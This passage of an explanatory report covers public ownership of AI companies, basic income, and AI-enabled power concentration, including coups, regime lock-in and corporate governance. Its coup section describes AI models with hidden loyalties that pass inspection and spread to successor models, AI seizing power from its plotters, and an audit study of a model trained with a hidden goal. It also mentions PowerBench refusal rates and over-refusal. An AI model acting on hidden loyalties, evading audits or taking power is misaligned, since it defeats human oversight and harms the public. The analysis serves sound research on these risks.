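Even the largest figure depends on money that the companies may not have. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so payments would have to come from dividends. Private investors would own the other half and receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in total to give the fund its 5%. Sanders acknowledges that many AI companies are not yet profitable.

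Neither plan appears close to taking effect. A source told Axios that the OpenAI talks were very preliminary in early July, and a deal might need an act of Congress (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). Roll Call reported in June that Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It has not become law, and it will have to be reintroduced if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

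Public ownership also creates a conflict of interest. A government that owns part of OpenAI loses money if it delays one of OpenAI's models for safety reasons, and the US government had delayed GPT-5.6 days before the news of the 5% proposal. If a safety rule cut share prices by 10%, the government's 5% of OpenAI would lose about $4 billion, which is trivial for the US Treasury. If the rule affected the whole industry, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion and each resident's yearly payment would fall by about $80, so voters might oppose the rule too.

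Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the government would have a reason never to let the companies fail. The bill forbids the fund from bailing them out, but a later Congress could find the money elsewhere. The commissioners would also have to promote both public safety and financial solvency (*American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*), and these goals will sometimes conflict.

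The federal government already has some of this conflict, because it takes 21% of corporate profits in tax and so gains whenever AI companies do well. But it also collects that tax from their competitors. If it owned shares in only a few developers, it would also gain when they shut competitors out, which would conflict with its role in enforcing competition law. A fund with non-voting shares in many companies, run separately from the regulators, would reduce the problem, but it would give up the control that Sanders wants.

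The US government's existing corporate stakes are a reason for caution. It has invested $27 billion in them, and Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) reports that they lack the special inspector general, congressional panel and standing audits that oversaw the 2008 bank rescue fund.

The companies may have their own reasons for offering shares. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) observes that a small donation before OpenAI sells shares to the public would cost the company relatively little and win it political goodwill. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026), Zuckerman suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic want protection against regulation, Chinese competition and poor profits.

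### Basic income and the rest of the world

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that taxes on AI companies or capital gains could pay for one if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour.

Altman helped to fund one of the largest American trials of regular cash payments, described in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes, Bartik and colleagues, 2024). For three years, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month, while a control group of 2,000 received $50. The first group worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group and earned about $1,500 a year less, excluding the payments. So the money did not make most people stop working, but the trial can't show how people would live if there were little paid work, because jobs were plentiful and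 participants knew that the payments would end.

Cost is a bigger obstacle. Paying $1,000 a month to every US resident would take about $4.1 trillion a year, nearly 15 times what Sanders's fund would pay out at 4%.

Altman's earlier plan was more ambitious than OpenAI's current offer. His essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) proposed an annual tax of 2.5% on the value of large companies, payable in shares, and a tax at the same rate on private land, with the proceeds going to every adult citizen. In about two years, the company tax would take as much of OpenAI as the one-off 5% stake. In 2024 he suggested instead giving everyone a share of an AI model's compute, which they could use, sell or donate.

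All these national plans leave out foreigners. A call-centre worker in Manila who loses a job to an American chatbot would get nothing from an American fund. Trammell and Patel expect the gap between countries to matter more as AI improves, because poor countries have grown by combining imported machines with cheap labour. If labour no longer adds much to production, these countries lose their main way of catching up.

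Sanders justifies public ownership by saying AI is built on the collective knowledge of humanity. By that reasoning, most of the people with a claim on AI live outside the United States. If the $7 trillion fund split its 4% payout among everyone in the world, each person would get about $34 a year.

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the United Nations' advisory body on AI, recommended a global fund to help poorer countries get compute, data and training. The fund would share access to AI more than the profits from it. The UN cannot tax companies, so the fund would rely on voluntary contributions from governments and businesses. It could also receive Windfall Clause payments, but only from companies that had signed the clause before they became rich.

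## Could a few people use AI to take or keep political power?

Even a dictator needs soldiers who follow orders, officials who carry out policies and workers who produce something to tax, and all of them can refuse. The main worry about AI and political power is that AI systems could one day do these people's jobs without refusing.

### The intelligence curse

Governments that rely on oil revenue often neglect their people, because better schools do not produce more oil. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) fear that AI will give other governments the same incentive. In their account, companies replace workers with cheaper AI, so governments collect less income tax and come to rely on taxing AI companies. Spending on schools and hospitals then no longer pays for itself through higher tax receipts. Most people can't put pressure on the government by striking, because nobody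 needs their work, and they have little income to tax. They lose their bargaining power just as they start to depend on the state for money.

Government budgets could give an early warning, and Drago and Laine suggest watching whether those of rich countries start to look more like those of oil states. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

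In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) makes a similar argument, though he presents it as an unlikely worst case. He points out that this outcome doesn't require a monopoly. Even if twenty companies compete to sell artificial workers, the rich and powerful still need fewer human ones, so competition law alone would not prevent the problem.

The comparison with oil is weaker than it sounds. The economist Paul Krugman calls the resource curse a "familiar though controversial proposition", and oil states have turned out very differently. Drago and Laine compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. They cite the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who think rulers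 pay for welfare when they fear a revolt. Norway did better than either country, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

Rich democracies have more in common with Norway. They already support millions of people who no longer work, and pensioners do well partly because they vote. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can break the curse, but doubt that many countries have them. The careers charity 80,000 Hours adds in *Extreme power concentration* that elections may come too rarely to matter if AI transforms the economy within a few years. Votes also count only if officials report them honestly and soldiers refuse to help a president who ignores the result. The intelligence curse is therefore much more dangerous if AI weakens those protections too.

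### Surveillance and protest

Some of the best evidence that AI helps rulers resist popular pressure comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) compared records of local unrest with government purchasing contracts and found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI after protests.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because protests often die down anyway. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects protests but is unrelated to what the police have bought. People protest more in good weather, but good weather increased unrest less where the authorities had bought more facial recognition. The companies that won the contracts also later developed more software, so repression and innovation supported each other.

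This is good evidence that AI can suppress local protest in a state that already has a powerful police force. It doesn't show that AI can turn a democracy into a dictatorship, or that China's government would have been in danger without AI.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different types of government across ten stages, from design to use. It finds features that help authoritarian rule, such as merged databases and weak oversight, in democracies as well as autocracies. Many of these systems are neither advanced nor accurate, which suggests that governments can misuse AI without waiting for it to improve. Because the comparison is descriptive, it can't establish how much such systems change a country's politics.

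### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what much better AI could do. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the paper. It covers both military coups, in which officers seize power by force, and executive coups, in which a head of government gradually removes every check on their power. Davidson's main example of an executive coup is Venezuela.

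Military coups are very rare in mature democracies, largely because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. That expectation matters because few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most will support whoever seems to be winning, as Davidson explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that the army supports them. If nobody contradicts them, they can succeed with only a tenth of the army.

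Forethought identifies three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

| Risk factor | Check that it removes | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers loyal to one leader | Soldiers and officials can refuse illegal orders | The army or government replaces many people with AI |
| AI with hidden loyalties | Institutions can inspect what they buy | Compromised AI passes inspection and enters important institutions |
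| Exclusive access to the best AI | Opponents have similar abilities | A few people get far more capable AI than anyone else |

A loyal AI workforce could arise without anyone plotting to create one. Suppose a country facing war buys robot soldiers in a hurry and trains them to obey both the law and the president. If nobody has decided which takes priority, the robots may follow an illegal order. Davidson thinks current US law might even allow the military to program such robots simply to obey the commander-in-chief.

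A model with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve its owner while favouring somebody else's interests when it mattered. Forethought considers senior executives at AI developers the most likely source of such loyalties, and worries that compromised models could pass them on to the models they help build. In 2025 it thought giving a prominent model a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing would still be very difficult.

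Exclusive access to advanced AI could help a leader plan a political campaign, find weaknesses in the constitution or break into military computers. Developers already use new models internally before releasing them. If AI also replaced most of a developer's researchers, fewer people would know what its best models could do.

All these scenarios assume AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. Most of the military scenarios also require robots that can replace soldiers. AI has improved greatly since Forethought published its analysis in April 2025, but no country has an army of such robots. The executive coup is therefore the more immediate concern, because it relies on office work, such as watching opponents and finding reasons to prosecute them, and can happen gradually.

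### Would the plotters succeed?

A leader who replaced people with AI might lose control of the AI. Forethought accepts this and expects some coups to succeed only until the AI takes power for itself. The danger might deter a cautious leader, but a plotter could not easily ask many people to check the AI, since most would oppose the plot.

Competition is a better reason for optimism. 80,000 Hours notes that AI progress might not accelerate sharply, slower developers might catch up, and competing companies might keep selling good models to everybody. A president's opponents could then use AI of similar quality to challenge the president's lawyers and expose propaganda. But competition between developers does not stop an army from giving one person command of all its robots.

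Slow adoption would also help. Armies and government departments take years to replace equipment, which gives courts and legislators time to notice a dangerous chain of command. Forethought replies that a war or an arms race could speed up adoption. It also describes a company that secretly builds its own robot army and so doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt AI. But that company would still need factories, materials and electricity, and it would have to hide them. I would need to see how AI could get around those limits before I considered this the most worrying scenario.

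### How much of a lead is enough?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world. Whether a developer gets one depends on how far ahead it is and how fast AI is improving. Suppose that some measure of AI capability doubles every d months, and that the second-best developer follows the same path L months behind:

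leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(L/d)

A six-month lead makes the leader's AI about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival's if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Bostrom therefore thought that one project would probably be alone in front if AI went from human level to far beyond it within days, but not if the change took decades.

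Nobody knows how much political power such a ratio would give. AI that is 64 times as capable on some test may not be 64 times as good at winning a war. The lead also has to last long enough for its holder to use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders were not willing to start another world war.

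Seizing power in one country could require a much smaller lead, because a president or general already controls part of the state. Forethought fears that a coup in the leading AI country could then be a step towards controlling other countries. This is possible, but foreign governments would have strong reasons to resist, and some of them have nuclear weapons.

### Could a regime become permanent?

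Dictatorships usually end because the ruler dies, supporters change sides, the public revolts or another country intervenes. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI could remove most of these causes. A regime could store its goals digitally and have AI systems, which don't age, enforce them. It could also keep many copies of the goals and replace any that changed.

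A simple example shows why copying helps. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, independently of the others, and the regime follows the majority and repairs the rest. With three copies, the chance that most are corrupted is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is 0.03%, and with five copies it falls to about 0.001%. Both figures assume the copies make errors independently. If every copy misunderstands the original goals in the same way, the majority will be wrong.

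Finnveden and colleagues conclude that it is technologically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, though they do not claim that this is likely. Their argument assumes that people have learned to make AI pursue the goals they intend, and that no outside power can destroy the institution. The institution would therefore need either overwhelming strength or the agreement of the other major powers.

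In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) sensibly insist on separate evidence for each step. Delegating decisions to AI or concentrating power does not by itself make a loss of control permanent. They define a loss of control as permanent only if people have no realistic way to recover their influence. An AI-supported dictatorship that lasted fifty years would be a disaster but would not meet that definition.

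### Rules, audits and shared control

Developers could train models to refuse to help with a coup. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how 24 American and Chinese models respond when a user asks for help gaining power at someone else's expense. On average, the models refused 23.6% of these requests. They refused 13.8% when an individual would lose power and 41.3% when a whole society would.

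A higher refusal rate isn't always better, since a user who wants their boss's job may be entitled to seek it. Martorell and colleagues also found no clear sign that models refused these requests more often when the user was already powerful, which is more worrying because coups usually come from people who already have power. The test used single messages with the models' reasoning switched off, so models might do better in ordinary use, though they might do worse against someone who split a plan into harmless-looking parts.

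Training a model to obey the law would help, but a president can claim that an order is legal, and courts may take months to decide. Keeping military AI neutral during a constitutional crisis is not enough either because, as Davidson points out, a coup could succeed with 10% of the machines if the other 90% did nothing.

Governments may also demand models with fewer restrictions. Forethought hopes that contracts will help, because a government can't rewrite a company's terms on its own. However, a government can still punish a company that refuses to change them. In early 2026 the US Defense Department wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the department labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

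Independent audits could look for hidden loyalties. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not inspect its internal workings or training data, failed. Auditors therefore need that access, which companies may be reluctant to give. The hidden goal was also much simpler than a loyalty that a capable developer would try to conceal.

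Sharing access would make it harder for one group to get far ahead. Forethought wants strategic AI to be widely available, including to legislators from every major party, but would restrict military AI to several government bodies that watch one another. Open-weight models would spread access further but make misuse harder to stop. For dangerous abilities, Forethought's compromise seems better than giving access to only one group or to everyone, because a few dozen independent overseers could prevent a monopoly without giving every criminal the same tools.

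It also recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers. This protects against a single compromised product only if the suppliers are independent. Two drone manufacturers that use the same developer's model share that model's weaknesses, and there are few frontier developers to choose from.

A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought answers that some coups are opportunistic, so it helps to make coups difficult. This seems right, but it means the safeguards have to be in place before anyone is strong enough to block them.

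### Can AI companies restrain their own leaders?

Anthropic's unusual structure is meant to balance profit against its public mission. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors. The founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. This control comes from a special share, since Amodei owns only about 2% of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

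Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the Trust chooses four of the seven directors and the founders' votes control the other three seats. So the Trust has real power, but the founders helped choose its first members. Stokel-Walker interviewed a law professor who could find no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

The Trust does not have final control either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule it. Requiring the employees' support is a useful check while Anthropic has thousands of them, but it would be a weaker one if AI replaced most of them and only a few loyal people remained.

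OpenAI's non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director of the company. Its safety committee can also stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety standards. But Stokel-Walker notes that Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee would have to intervene to stop a release.

The OpenAI Foundation supervises the company, but their boards are mostly made up of the same people. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, found that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. The other two were Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who wasn't on the company's board. Two bank chief executives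 had joined OpenAI's boards in July, as the company considered selling shares to the public in 2027 (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

The clearest test so far came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave and investors applied pressure. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not make its decision last. The episode also shows that employees do not always restrain their leaders, since here they protected one from the board.

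OpenAI has since changed its structure, and Anthropic's is different, so the events of 2023 do not prove that either company's oversight would fail now. But neither company has yet shown that its overseers can stop a popular chief executive when a lot of money is at stake. Even an excellent board would offer little protection against a president who ordered the company to cooperate.

### A joint international project

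Governments could instead develop the most advanced AI together. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop it. If countries kept to the agreement, no developer would have to skip safety tests to stay ahead of a rival. One well-protected project might also be harder for spies and criminals to steal from.

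Forethought warns that a single project would make a coup easier. No equally advanced developer could check its models for hidden loyalties, and without competitors, the project would have less reason to share its best AI. A serious flaw in the models would affect every government that relied on them.

International control would reduce some of this danger. If several governments had to approve each important decision, one head of state could not take over the project by replacing its director. But the country hosting the computers could seize them. Most of the world's AI compute belongs to American companies, so other members' votes might count only as long as the United States chose to respect them.

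The Quebec Agreement of 1943 is a discouraging precedent. In it, Britain and the United States promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone else without each other's consent. A 1946 US law ended most of their nuclear cooperation, and Britain lost its veto soon afterwards.

Countries could also agree to inspect one another's projects and limit how fast they advance, without merging them. Inspectors could miss a secret project, and rivalry would continue. But each country would still have experts who understood the technology and could challenge the others' claims. If inspection can slow development enough for proper testing, it is the safer choice. A merger makes more sense if inspection fails, but the members would still need to agree on who controls the computers before building anything.
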